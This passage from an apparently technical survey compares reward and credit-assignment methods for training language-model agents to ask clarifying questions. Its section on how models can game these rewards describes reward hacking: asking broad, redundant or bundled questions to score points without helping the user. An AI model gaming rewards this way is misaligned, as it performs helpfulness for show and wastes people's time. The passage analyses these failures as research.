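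Tang and colleagues tested existing models without training any, so their results don't show whether training could fix this weakness. The agents also had an optimization program. Before asking about a return time, an agent could have used the program to try an earlier one and check whether the plan changed. Training might teach agents to do that, or a developer could write it as a rule.

The benchmark also makes asking harder than it would be in many workplaces. The simulated operator answers only specific questions, so an agent that asks whether there are any other constraints gets no useful reply. A real dispatcher would probably mention the vehicle that had to be back by 10:00. HiL-Bench rejects broad questions too. Both rules stop an agent from getting every answer with one question, but they also prevent it from starting with a broad question, which is a sensible way to begin a conversation.

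Guessing worked better when the operator could reject a bad plan. After up to two revisions, GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, though it had hardly asked anything. The other three models ended with losses between 0.42 and 0.45. Training that rewarded only the final plan could therefore teach an agent to submit a guess and wait for corrections.

Real people may correct an agent less helpfully than a simulated user would. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator, and 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to fix it. When an ordinary language model played the operator, only 7% of its replies did. An agent trained with that model could learn to rely on corrections that a busy manager wouldn't give.

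## Rewards that teach a model to ask

If agents guess because their training rewarded guessing, a different reward should teach them to ask. Researchers have tried rewards ranging from a check of the final answer to a detailed grade for every question. A reward that specifies more about what makes a question good leaves the model less to work out for itself.

### Labels on single replies

Companies turn a language model into an assistant partly by training it on people's preferences. An annotator reads a conversation and picks the best of the possible next replies, without seeing what would happen afterward. Suppose one reply to the manager is a finished sales report and the other is "Fiscal or calendar quarters?" The annotator may well choose the report, even if it covers the wrong months, because it looks complete and the question looks like a delay.

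In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models tend to assume one meaning because their replies are judged before the conversation continues. They therefore continue the conversation before scoring a reply. They use short factual questions with several accepted answers, and treat each answer as what a different user wanted. If the model asks a clarifying question, a simulator replies for each user and the model then answers. A reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

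Suppose ten managers send the same request, and seven mean calendar quarters while three mean fiscal quarters. Writing the calendar report satisfies seven managers. Asking which they mean satisfies all ten if the model uses the replies correctly, so asking scores higher. If all ten mean calendar quarters, the two options score the same, and the model should write the report without asking. This tie-break discourages useless questions, but a question that helps only one manager in ten still scores higher than not asking, no matter how much it annoys the other nine.

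The researchers trained models on these comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. They first tested models that always asked one question, and scored them with F1, which compares the answers users got with the answers they wanted. Llama 3 scored 31.5 after learning to imitate example questions. Further training with an ordinary reward model, built from 3.8 million preferences between single replies, left the score at 30.9. Training on the simulated outcomes instead raised it to 36.5.

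Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognizing clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% compared with 55.4%). This fits the training signal, which depended on whether asking improved the answers, not on whether people considered the question ambiguous.

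### Keeping the best conversations

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had already used the result of a conversation to select good questions. They gave GPT-4 an invented user's profile and a request, such as what wine to serve with steak, and had it write an ideal personalized reply. A smaller model that couldn't see the profile then held ten conversations with a simulated user about the same request. The program kept the conversation *s* that made the ideal reply *g* most probable under the original model:

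*s*\* = argmax_s log *p*₀(*g* | request, *s*)

The model learned to imitate its own questions from the conversations the program kept, and the cycle repeated. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's 72% of the time. When other language models played the user, this figure peaked at 65% or 62%, depending on the model.

Training on questions alone made the model forget how to answer, so it kept asking. Andukuri and colleagues fixed this by also training it on replies it had written after the selected conversations. Training it on GPT-4's ideal replies instead taught it to make things up, because those replies used facts from the user's profile that the model had never asked about. The program set the number of questions in each conversation, so the model didn't learn when to stop asking.

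Keeping only the best conversation discards information about how good the others were. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each conversation by its reward, and reports better results than selecting the best conversations or using DPO. To give the agent a reason to stop asking, the paper multiplies the reward by γ^*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that someone has to choose. If γ is 0.9 and the right sales report is worth 10, asking the manager one question gives 9. The agent should therefore ask if it is 70% sure of the quarters, but not if it is 98% sure.

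### Scoring the whole conversation

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply asks about the details first. A language model that judges helpfulness rates the reply with code higher. Both replies score zero when the program is tested, since one contains the wrong program and the other contains none. The benefit of asking appears only when the conversation continues.

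CollabLLM's multi-turn reward therefore scores a reply by where it is likely to lead. For the model's reply *m*_j at turn *j*, the reward is

MR(*m*_j) = E[ *R*\*(*t*_1:j, future turns | *g*) ]

Here *t*_1:j is the conversation up to and including the reply, *g* is the user's hidden goal, and E is the average over ways the conversation might continue. The program estimates this average by having the model talk with a simulated user for up to *w* more turns. With *w* = 0, the formula becomes an ordinary reward for the immediate reply.

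The score for a conversation has three parts:

*R*\* = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference solution. Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for it. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, using several algorithms. They compared it with the untrained model, both with and without an instruction to ask clarifying questions. A simulated user worked with each model on articles, code and mathematics. The table shows results for the version trained with DPO on conversations generated during training.

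| Model | Article similarity to the original | Code that passed | Mathematics correct | Interactivity (articles, code, mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46, 22, 44 |
| Told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92, 52, 60 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model on the task results, but the gain on each task is only two to four points. Interactivity improved far more, which is less impressive because the reward included a rating of it. The comparison of different values of *w* is better evidence that looking ahead helps, because on the article task, rewards that considered future turns worked better than the same score applied immediately.

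The model partly just learned to ask more often. After training on code, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a test about written passages, up from 16% before training. But it also asked about 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 paid online workers, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model. People using CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted model. One participant liked how CollabLLM raised "things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information.

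This evidence is valuable because real people preferred the trained model and finished sooner with it. However, the study required at least eight turns of conversation, and participants began with only a rough idea of what to write. Someone who needs a short report before a meeting might be less patient.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended training on conversations to several kinds of interaction, using eight environments with simulated users. In one, the model has to find out what is missing from a vague request, and in another it has to learn someone's travel preferences. Others include a guessing game and a task that involves persuading the user. The model earns points as it makes progress, and GRPO compares the total scores of several conversations about the same task.

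The total can be the sum of the points, or points earned at turn *j* can first be multiplied by γ^(*j*−1), so that early progress counts for more. If γ is 0.8, a point earned on the third turn is worth 0.64. Qian and colleagues found that how they computed the total mattered more than how they divided rewards among the turns. But when they gave each turn only its raw points, most turns got no reward and training collapsed.

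The models also had to imitate example conversations before reinforcement learning, or their progress stalled early. With this preparation, gains exceeded 100% in some environments, presumably because the models had learned to ask some useful questions that the reward could reinforce. In tests with real people, the trained models sometimes did better than with simulated users, because people offered helpful guidance.

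### Rewarding the discovery of hidden facts

Rewarding a question for the information it obtains gives the model more direct guidance. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used writing tasks contributed by professionals in 25 fields. They gave the model each task's objective and background facts, but hid the recommended procedure and the requirements for the final document. The model could ask up to five questions. Each earned 1 point if the simulated user drew on at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

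GPT-4o then wrote the document, and another language model checked it against the hidden requirements. The documents met an average of 65% of the requirements with questions from the trained 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for the same model before training and 46% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The examples were synthetic conversations written by a model that could see the hidden information. Imitating them evidently didn't teach the smaller model to find what was missing in new tasks.

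Three human annotators compared 30 pairs of questions from the trained model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's question in 62% of cases and o3-mini's in 20%. But they judged how inspiring the questions would be in a brainstorming session, not how quickly a busy person could answer them. Every task also had hidden information, so training gave the model no incentive to learn when not to ask.

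Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested models on complete requests as well as vague ones. They took real requests to a commercial assistant, listed the goals and details in each, and made two vaguer versions. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". Seven existing models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked questions about fewer than 11% of the vague requests.

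Their training method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible conversations in advance. At each point, a stronger language model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions. A simulated user answers them, and each useful answer leads to another point in the map. The reward for a question is

*R* = α × min(new details, cap) + average of (*F*₁ − λ*L*)

The average is over possible continuations of the conversation. *F*₁ measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, *L* is the number of questions, and λ is the penalty for each one. A question can therefore earn a reward both for what it reveals immediately and for how it affects the rest of the conversation.

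This table shows how often different versions of Qwen3.5-27B asked a question:

| Version | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Imitating the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Telling the model to ask made it ask about complete requests almost as often as vague ones, whereas both kinds of training taught it to tell them apart. The version that only imitated the best conversations was almost as restrained as the one trained by comparing the rewards of alternative questions. That comparison is therefore probably not the main reason for the model's restraint, although the paper credits it.

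The DialogGRPO model also learned from questions written by another model, not from its own attempts. Training gives each proposed question a weight of exp(*A*/β), where *A* is how much better it scored than the alternatives and β controls how strongly *A* affects the weight. These weights are always positive, so the model learns to imitate all the questions, but the better ones more strongly. On an unfamiliar set of ambiguous factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1% but still far below its rate on requests like those in training.

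### Grading the questions themselves

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to measure what makes a question good before rewarding it. Their question module for coding agents, CLARITI, matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

To find out which facts matter, the researchers sorted the information in bug reports into six categories, such as error information, software versions and expected behavior. They ran an agent on 700 reports with different categories missing, and fitted a model that used the remaining categories to predict whether the agent would succeed. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is how much adding that category changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the six can be added. Error information received a weight of 0.340, and expected behavior 0.105. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking is only a rough guide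 to which categories matter most.

A language model estimated which questions users could answer. It counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. A user can usually share an error message or a version number, but probably doesn't know the order in which internal components run. The full report only approximates the user's knowledge, since a real user may know more or less than they wrote down.

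The reward averages four scores:

*R* = ¼ (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The first three scores are based on the share of questions that ask for something new, the share that differ from the other questions, and the share that have an answer in the full report. The relevance score uses the weights for the six categories. The program checks the scores in order and gives no reward to a set of questions that fails any check.

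On 250 shortened bug reports, the coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three bugs. It fixed 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports. Of CLARITI's questions, 26.4% were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. The reward measures the average quality of the questions, not how much they uncover in total, so a weak question lowers the score. This probably helps explain why CLARITI asked fewer questions.

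Leaving answerability out of the reward reduced the agent's success rate to 24.4%, and leaving out relevance reduced it to 32.0%. The grades helped, but still only about 37% of the trained module's questions were answerable, almost the same share as for GPT-5.

In SpeakRL, Acikgoz and colleagues used another language model to grade each question on a more general rubric, which covers qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. They trained the model on about 25,000 synthetic conversations labeled to show where clarification is needed, which gives it a lot of help in deciding when to ask.

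Success on travel and restaurant bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, although the model wasn't rewarded for either. Better questions seem to have made the model better at the task, but most of the gain didn't require the rubric, because DPO training on successful conversations paired with versions without the clarifying questions reached 45.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, graded the questions and played the user in the test, so the results may look better than they would with real customers.

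### How models can game these rewards

A model can earn a high reward with questions that would be little use to a real person. Huang and colleagues give a question one point whether it reaches one hidden sentence or ten, so a broad question is a safe choice. When the task was to plan mathematics lessons, their trained model asked the teacher how to create a flexible framework that adapts to the students. The simulated user could answer from the hidden procedure, but a real teacher might reasonably reply that working this out was the assistant's job. Their formula also doesn't exclude sentences the user has already revealed, so a model could earn another point by asking for the same fact again.

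Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that, without the check for redundancy, a model could score well for answerability by asking for facts already in the bug report. For example, it could ask for the exit code when the report said that the program had failed with exit code 1. When they penalized redundant questions, the model could still ask the same few general questions about versions and steps for every bug, so they added the diversity score. The answerability score then discouraged specific but highly technical questions that users couldn't answer.

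Rewarding a model for the number of facts it gets per question creates a different incentive, to combine several questions into one. Zhang, Bao and colleagues cap the immediate reward so that a single question can't dominate training, but they still want the model to obtain several details at once. A manager might find one message with five questions no easier to handle than five separate messages.

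Needless questions are hardest to prevent when the reward depends only on the questions. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that SpeakRL doesn't penalize needless questions and that this could lead to long or repetitive questioning. A small penalty, like the one in the HiL-Bench training experiment, may not be enough to prevent them. A length penalty like CollabLLM's helps, but a needless question still increases the reward if it raises the interactivity rating by more than the penalty.

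### How much the models learned for themselves

All of these methods depend on decisions that developers made, often with help from other language models.

| Method | What the developers supplied | What the model had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences based on later turns | Intended answers, example questions, a tie-break against asking | Which questions lead to right answers, and when asking helps |
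| STaR-GATE | User profiles, ideal replies, number of questions | Which questions make the ideal reply more likely |
| CollabLLM | Hidden goals, reference solutions, length penalty, interactivity rating | When and what to ask, and how to use the answers |
| UserRL | Hidden goals, points for progress, example conversations | How to make progress over several turns |
| Reward for hidden sentences | Hidden instructions, limit of five questions | What information users tend to leave out |
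| DialogGRPO | Hidden details, proposed questions, penalty per question | Which kinds of question to ask in which situation |
| CLARITI | Full bug reports, category weights, four grades | Which questions suit each bug, and how many to ask |
| SpeakRL | Labels showing when to ask, rubric for questions | How to word a good question |

Using hidden goals in training shouldn't count against the claim that a model learned to ask end-to-end. Even a pure outcome reward needs them, because the simulated user relies on them to answer questions and the program checks the result against them. Labels, rubrics and category weights should count against the claim, because they give the model information about asking that it would otherwise have to discover.

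None of these methods is end-to-end in the strict sense, in which one policy learns to ask and act from outcome reward alone. CollabLLM and UserRL fit the loose sense best, because a single model asks, acts, and learns from scores for whole conversations. SpeakRL also fits it, but its data and rubric specify much more about when and what to ask. CLARITI and the model that Huang and colleagues trained don't fit even the loose sense, because they ask the questions and a different model does the task.

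The models still had to learn things that nobody had written down as rules. For example, nobody told CollabLLM which details to ask about when a user wants a program that splits up text. It had to learn from simulated conversations that settling such details early leads to better results. But its reward always included the interactivity rating, so the experiment can't show whether task success and a length penalty would have been enough on their own.

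Vijayvargiya and colleagues and Huang and colleagues decided against a pure outcome reward for mostly practical reasons. Vijayvargiya and colleagues would have had to run a coding agent for up to 30 steps to score each set of questions, and the result wouldn't have shown which question helped. Cheaper computing would make those runs less expensive but wouldn't solve the second problem. Huang and colleagues expected that scoring long documents against an incomplete reference would give too weak a signal, especially early in training, when useful questions are rare.

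## Credit assignment across turns

An outcome reward shows whether a conversation succeeded, but not which turn determined the result. Working that out is called credit assignment. It is especially hard for clarifying questions, because they come early and the model can still fail at the task after the user gives a perfect answer.

### A good question in a failed attempt

Suppose the manager means fiscal quarters, and the model considers fiscal and calendar quarters equally likely. GRPO runs the request four times:

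| Attempt | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks "Fiscal or calendar quarters?", hears "fiscal", then leaves out October by mistake | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Asks "Could you tell me more about the report?", hears "It's for the board", and happens to choose fiscal quarters | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Chooses fiscal quarters without asking | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Chooses calendar quarters without asking | 0 | −1 |

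The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for attempt 1 and +1 for attempt 2. GRPO applies that number to every word the model wrote in the attempt. The update therefore makes the sharp question in attempt 1 less likely and the vague question in attempt 2 more likely. Attempt 1 failed because October was missing, but the update penalizes the question as much as the omission.

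*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls attempts like the first one "honorable failures". Long tasks create more opportunities for them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. If an agent makes one fatal mistake at turn 3, GRPO penalizes dozens of sensible later steps as much as the mistake itself.

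Outcome reward isn't biased against asking, though. Suppose the model gets the report right 80% of the time after the sharp question and 50% of the time when it guesses. Asking then gets more reward on average, but the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 18 attempts of each kind. A model that asks in 2% of attempts, like the untrained one in the DialogGRPO experiment, would need about 900 attempts to ask 18 questions.

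Kong and colleagues also measured how often all five attempts at a task got the same score early in training, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened in 38% of the groups of five attempts in the UserRL environments, 31% in ColBench, a collaborative coding benchmark, and 76% in τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Wang, Dai and colleagues call this "advantage collapse" in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (2026).

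### Estimating what each turn is worth

The most direct remedy is to go back to the moment after the manager's reply and let the model finish the report several times. If it succeeds in eight of ten tries, the conversation was worth about 0.8 at that point, whatever happened in attempt 1. Zhang proves that comparing runs from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of how much an action matters, provided both runs continue in the same way. Researchers can restore a simulated manager and a set of files, but not a real manager. The extra runs also take a lot of computing, as do CollabLLM's simulated future turns.

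A cheaper option is to train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected final reward at each point. Let *V*_n be its estimate before turn *n*. If only the final result earns a reward, the change in value over an earlier turn is

δ_n = γ*V*_(n+1) − *V*_n

and for the last turn it is the reward minus *V*_n. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, then combine these changes into an advantage for each turn:

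*A*_n = δ_n + γλ*A*_(n+1)

Here γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much later events affect the credit for an earlier turn.

Suppose the critic estimates 0.5 before the sharp question and 0.8 after the reply "fiscal". With γ = 0.99, the question's own change is +0.29, and the botched report's is −0.8. If λ is 0, the question gets +0.29 and the report gets the full −0.8. With λ = 0.9, which worked best in the *Turn-PPO* experiments, the question gets 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42 because the mistake came right after it. If the mistake came 20 turns later, only about 10% of the −0.8 would count against the question.

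If λ is set to 0, the model would learn only from the critic's estimates, which may be wrong. With a high λ, the model relies more on the actual result, which brings back the noise.

*Turn-PPO* gives good evidence that a critic can make training more stable. The researchers trained models on WebShop, a simulated online store, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. GRPO collapsed in three of five comparisons, while PPO with a critic didn't collapse in any. Estimating values once per turn instead of once per token (a word or piece of a word) helped less. The largest improvement on WebShop was from 0.77 to 0.80, though the gains on Sokoban were larger.

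*VETTA* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) estimates value for both turns and tokens. The turn's advantage sets the average credit for a message, and the token estimates shift credit between its parts. If a message asks about both chart colors and the type of quarter, this could in principle give more credit to the useful question. On WebShop, VETTA raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to 76.0%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it reached 52.2%, compared with 50.7% for Turn-PPO and 38.1% for GRPO.

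*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also compares turns, but without a critic. It compares what happened after similar situations in different attempts, giving more weight to situations whose text is most alike. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 90.6% of household tasks, compared with 70.3% when trained with GRPO. However, this method would still rate the sharp question below average, because all four attempts start from the same request and the sharp question led to a 0, while the average was 0.5.

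None of these three methods was tested on clarifying questions. The household and shopping tasks have no user who can supply a missing detail, so the results show better credit assignment in long tasks but not whether the methods help an agent ask better questions.

### Critics that know the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) gives the critic the simulated user's hidden information, which the model asking the questions can't see. The paper tests this method on ColBench, where the model receives a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten exchanges with the simulated user. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final code passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

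The critic is a language model that can read the reference solution. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one of which scored higher. Its score for a message *a* of *L* tokens is

*A*(*a*) = (1/*L*) Σ_l log [ *p*_critic(*a*_l | conversation, solution) / *p*_original(*a*_l | conversation, solution) ]

The critic scores each message, and its training raises the total score of the messages in the better conversation relative to the worse one. The trained critic then ranks 16 possible messages at each turn, and DPO trains the model to prefer a message from the top half to one from the bottom half.

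This table shows the share of functions that passed every test:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 31.9% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 41.8% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% | not tested |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 45.6% |

Without the hidden information, training with the critic did worse than DPO applied to whole conversations, which uses no critic. The method also trailed DPO when trained on 3,000 conversations, and pulled ahead only with more data.

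SWEET-RL comes closer to strict end-to-end learning than the methods in the previous section. One model asks questions, writes the code and decides when to submit it, and the reward depends only on the tests. Nobody rated its questions or told the critic what a good question looks like, although the critic had the reference solution. But every ColBench task leaves out details and there is no penalty for asking, so training didn't reward the model for learning when not to ask.

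A simpler approach is to have an existing language model judge each turn. Zhou and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which they gave the reference solution but did not train for the task. Using it to choose the best of several messages improved the results only a little, because its choices depended on length and format instead of usefulness. A stronger judge would probably do better, but it would still grade how good a question looks, as SpeakRL's judge does.

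### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Information-gain rewards avoid this by measuring what each turn changed. Wang and colleagues train search agents by rewarding each turn for how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. *CIGPO* (2026) extends this work to agents that read evidence over several turns, and *A²TGPO* (2026) extends it by comparing each turn's gain only with gains at the same position in other attempts. If the turns were questions to a user, a first question would be compared only with other first questions.

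InfoPO doesn't need the correct answer to compute its information reward. It takes the model's next message, *y*, and compares how probable it is with the user's real reply *o* and with the placeholder "No information found":

*r* = (1/*L*) Σ_k [ log π(*y*_k | history, *o*) − log π(*y*_k | history, placeholder) ]

After the user replies "fiscal", the model queries the database for August to October, which it would have been less likely to do without that reply. The question that prompted the reply therefore earns a reward even if the report later goes wrong. A question that drew the reply "It's for the board" would earn less, unless the model used that reply in its next message.

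A question can earn the information reward if the reply changes the model's next message, even when it doesn't improve the result. For example, if the manager mentions that the meeting is on Thursday and the model repeats this, the question that prompted the remark earns credit. Kong and colleagues therefore combine the information reward with the outcome reward. With both rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.455 across their benchmarks. With the information reward alone, it averaged 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267.

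They also give information more weight when all the attempts at a task score about the same, and less when the scores differ. This makes sense when the agent can't learn anything from the scores. But in the four-attempt example the scores differ as much as they can, so the sharp question would get the least credit for the information it gains.

On ColBench, InfoPO raised the model's success rate from 14.0% to 42.6%, compared with 35.2% for the best rival training method. Unlike UserRL's models, it didn't need to imitate example conversations first. On τ²-Bench, its gains over the best rivals were at most 1.3 percentage points, even though that benchmark had the most groups with identical scores. τ²-Bench has only 178 tasks, and its conversations often last more than 30 turns, so information rewards may not be enough in long tasks with little training data.

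On the UserRL and ColBench tasks, the model's conversations got longer early in training, and it also learned to ask its most informative questions in the first few turns. Under UserRL's own training method, conversations got shorter from the start, often because the model acted before it knew enough. Kong and colleagues also checked for vague questions that draw long replies. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were general ones.

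### How CIGAsk separates when to ask from what to ask

CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng released in September 2026, uses one reward for the content of a question and another for the decision to ask. Its main test is PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. In one example, the user requests "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

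The reward for content is the counterfactual information gain:

*IG* = log *P*_ref(*y*\* | history with the reply) − log *P*_ref(*y*\* | history without the reply)

Here *y*\* is the correct answer, and *P*_ref is its probability under a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. The gain is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, in nats. The program limits it to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiplies it by 0.3.

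The reward for the decision is the "asymmetric ambiguity bonus", which uses human labels of whether each query is ambiguous:

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

CIGAsk normalizes two sets of rewards separately. It adds the ambiguity bonus to the score for the final answer, normalizes the total across attempts, and applies the result to every word, as GRPO does. It also normalizes the information gains across all the questions in the group and adds each result only where the model asked that question.

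Returning to the four attempts, suppose the frozen model gives the right answer a probability of 50% without any reply. After "fiscal" the probability rises to 95%, a gain of log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64 nats. After "It's for the board" it rises to 55%, a gain of 0.10 nats. Normalizing these two gains gives +1 for the sharp question and −1 for the vague one. (The multiplier of 0.3 cancels out.) Leaving the ambiguity bonus aside for now, the totals are:

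- Sharp question: −1 + 1 = 0
- Vague question: +1 − 1 = 0

The update no longer penalizes the sharp question or favors the vague one. The botched report still gets −1, as it should.

Adding the ambiguity bonus changes the four rewards from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0.3, 1.3, 0.7 and −0.3. After normalization, the sharp question's total is +0.66 and the vague one's is +0.37, so both become more likely, but the sharp one more so.

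However, the normalization has some odd effects. If only one attempt asks a question, its information gain equals the average, so the normalized gain is 0 and even a good question gets no credit. This would be common early in training. If a model asks in 2% of attempts and makes five attempts per query, about 96% of the groups with any question contain only one. If two attempts each ask a question, the one with the higher gain always gets +1 and the other −1, even if the gains are 0.64 and 0.63.

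Li, Wu and Meng tested the two rewards by removing them from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's training.

| Training | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | F1 of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Outcome reward alone | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
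| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. Unlike information gain, it can favor a question even when only one attempt in the group asks. That matters for a model that rarely asks. Before reinforcement learning, this model never asked in the test, even though it had been trained to imitate about 1,300 example conversations. Without the bonus, the model's question turns also failed about twice as often. In these failures, it answered its own question without waiting for a reply or just restated the query.

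Information gain mattered more in a 3-billion-parameter model. When trained with the bonus but without information gain, the model asked about as often as the full version did, and almost all of its answers after asking were wrong.

Freezing the reference model also seems important. When Li, Wu and Meng measured information gain with the model in training, the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, and F1 fell to 0.607. A model in training can increase its measured gain by becoming less sure of the right answer when it hasn't seen the reply. If its probability of the right answer without the reply falls from 50% to 25%, and the reply still raises it to 95%, the gain roughly doubles to 1.34 nats, though the final answer is no better. But InfoPO also measures gain with the model in training and still improved, so freezing may matter more for some reward designs than for others.

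### False alarms and other limits

The full method asked questions in response to 26% of clear queries. Only 16% of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous, and at that rate about 61% of the model's questions would be unnecessary. With the same training, Google's Gemma-2-9B asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, so the method doesn't always produce such a high rate of false alarms.

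Li, Wu and Meng trained each version with only one random seed, so it's hard to tell how much the scores would vary between training runs. Their tests of different bonus sizes suggest the variation could be large. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. It would be strange if a bonus of 0.3 improved F1 but bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5 both made it worse. The difference between asking about 8.7% and 87.3% of ambiguous queries is probably too large to be chance, but the smaller differences in F1 may not be reliable.

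CIGAsk's models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the method needs both a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training query. A figure in a financial table has one correct answer, so a frozen model can easily calculate its probability. But many sales reports could be correct, and a model might give a good one a low probability just because its wording differs from the reference. CIGAsk fits end-to-end learning only in the loose sense, since its labels indicate when the model should have asked.

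### What this means for learning from outcomes alone

With outcome reward alone, the CIGAsk model went from never asking to asking about 8.7% of ambiguous queries, more than twice its rate on clear ones. This is still far too little for a useful assistant. But the training lasted at most 300 updates, and 84% of the queries were clear, so asking could rarely improve the result. The experiment shows that a model learns to ask only slowly from outcome reward under these conditions, but not that it can't learn this way.

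SWEET-RL suggests a way to speed up learning without telling the model when to ask. Its critic used the results of whole conversations and the reference solution to identify which messages mattered. A developer who wants strict end-to-end learning could therefore keep the reward tied to the outcome and improve how training divides credit among messages.

Larger models may need less of this help. If a model gets the report right 95% of the time after the sharp question, up from 80%, and still 50% of the time when it guesses, detecting the difference takes about 6 attempts of each kind instead of 18. The experiments fit this pattern, though they cover few model sizes. Information gain mattered less at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, and SWEET-RL's lead over ordinary DPO shrank from 6.0 percentage points at 8 billion parameters to 3.8 at 70 billion.

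But larger models also guess better. If a guess is right 90% of the time and asking raises this to 95%, detecting the benefit takes about 220 attempts with asking and 220 without. If a wrong report would do serious harm, the outcome reward would have to score it much lower to make that benefit visible.

Scale doesn't guarantee that a model will ask questions. If none of its attempts includes a question, even a perfect critic has no question to credit. CIGAsk's bonus doesn't solve this, because if every attempt at an ambiguous query gets the same −0.3, subtracting their average cancels it out. NJFun avoided the problem by choosing at random between its options. Similarly, a developer could tell a language model to ask in some of its training attempts, then let the outcomes determine which questions it keeps.

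## Teaching a model what an interruption costs

A model can learn from outcomes which questions lead to better reports, but not how much a particular manager minds being asked. In the original example, the question about quarters was worth 3. The agent should therefore ask if the penalty for interrupting the manager is 1, but guess if the manager is about to board a plane and the penalty is 4.

Training with a fixed penalty seems to rule this out. If developers subtract 2 for every question, the agent learns the right behavior for someone for whom 2 is the right penalty, and it asks both managers. A run-time rule like Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' avoids the problem because a developer can change the penalty without retraining.

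The usual reply is that the price can be part of what the model reads. Training can draw a new price *c* for each conversation, show it to the model, and reward

outcome − *c* × number of questions

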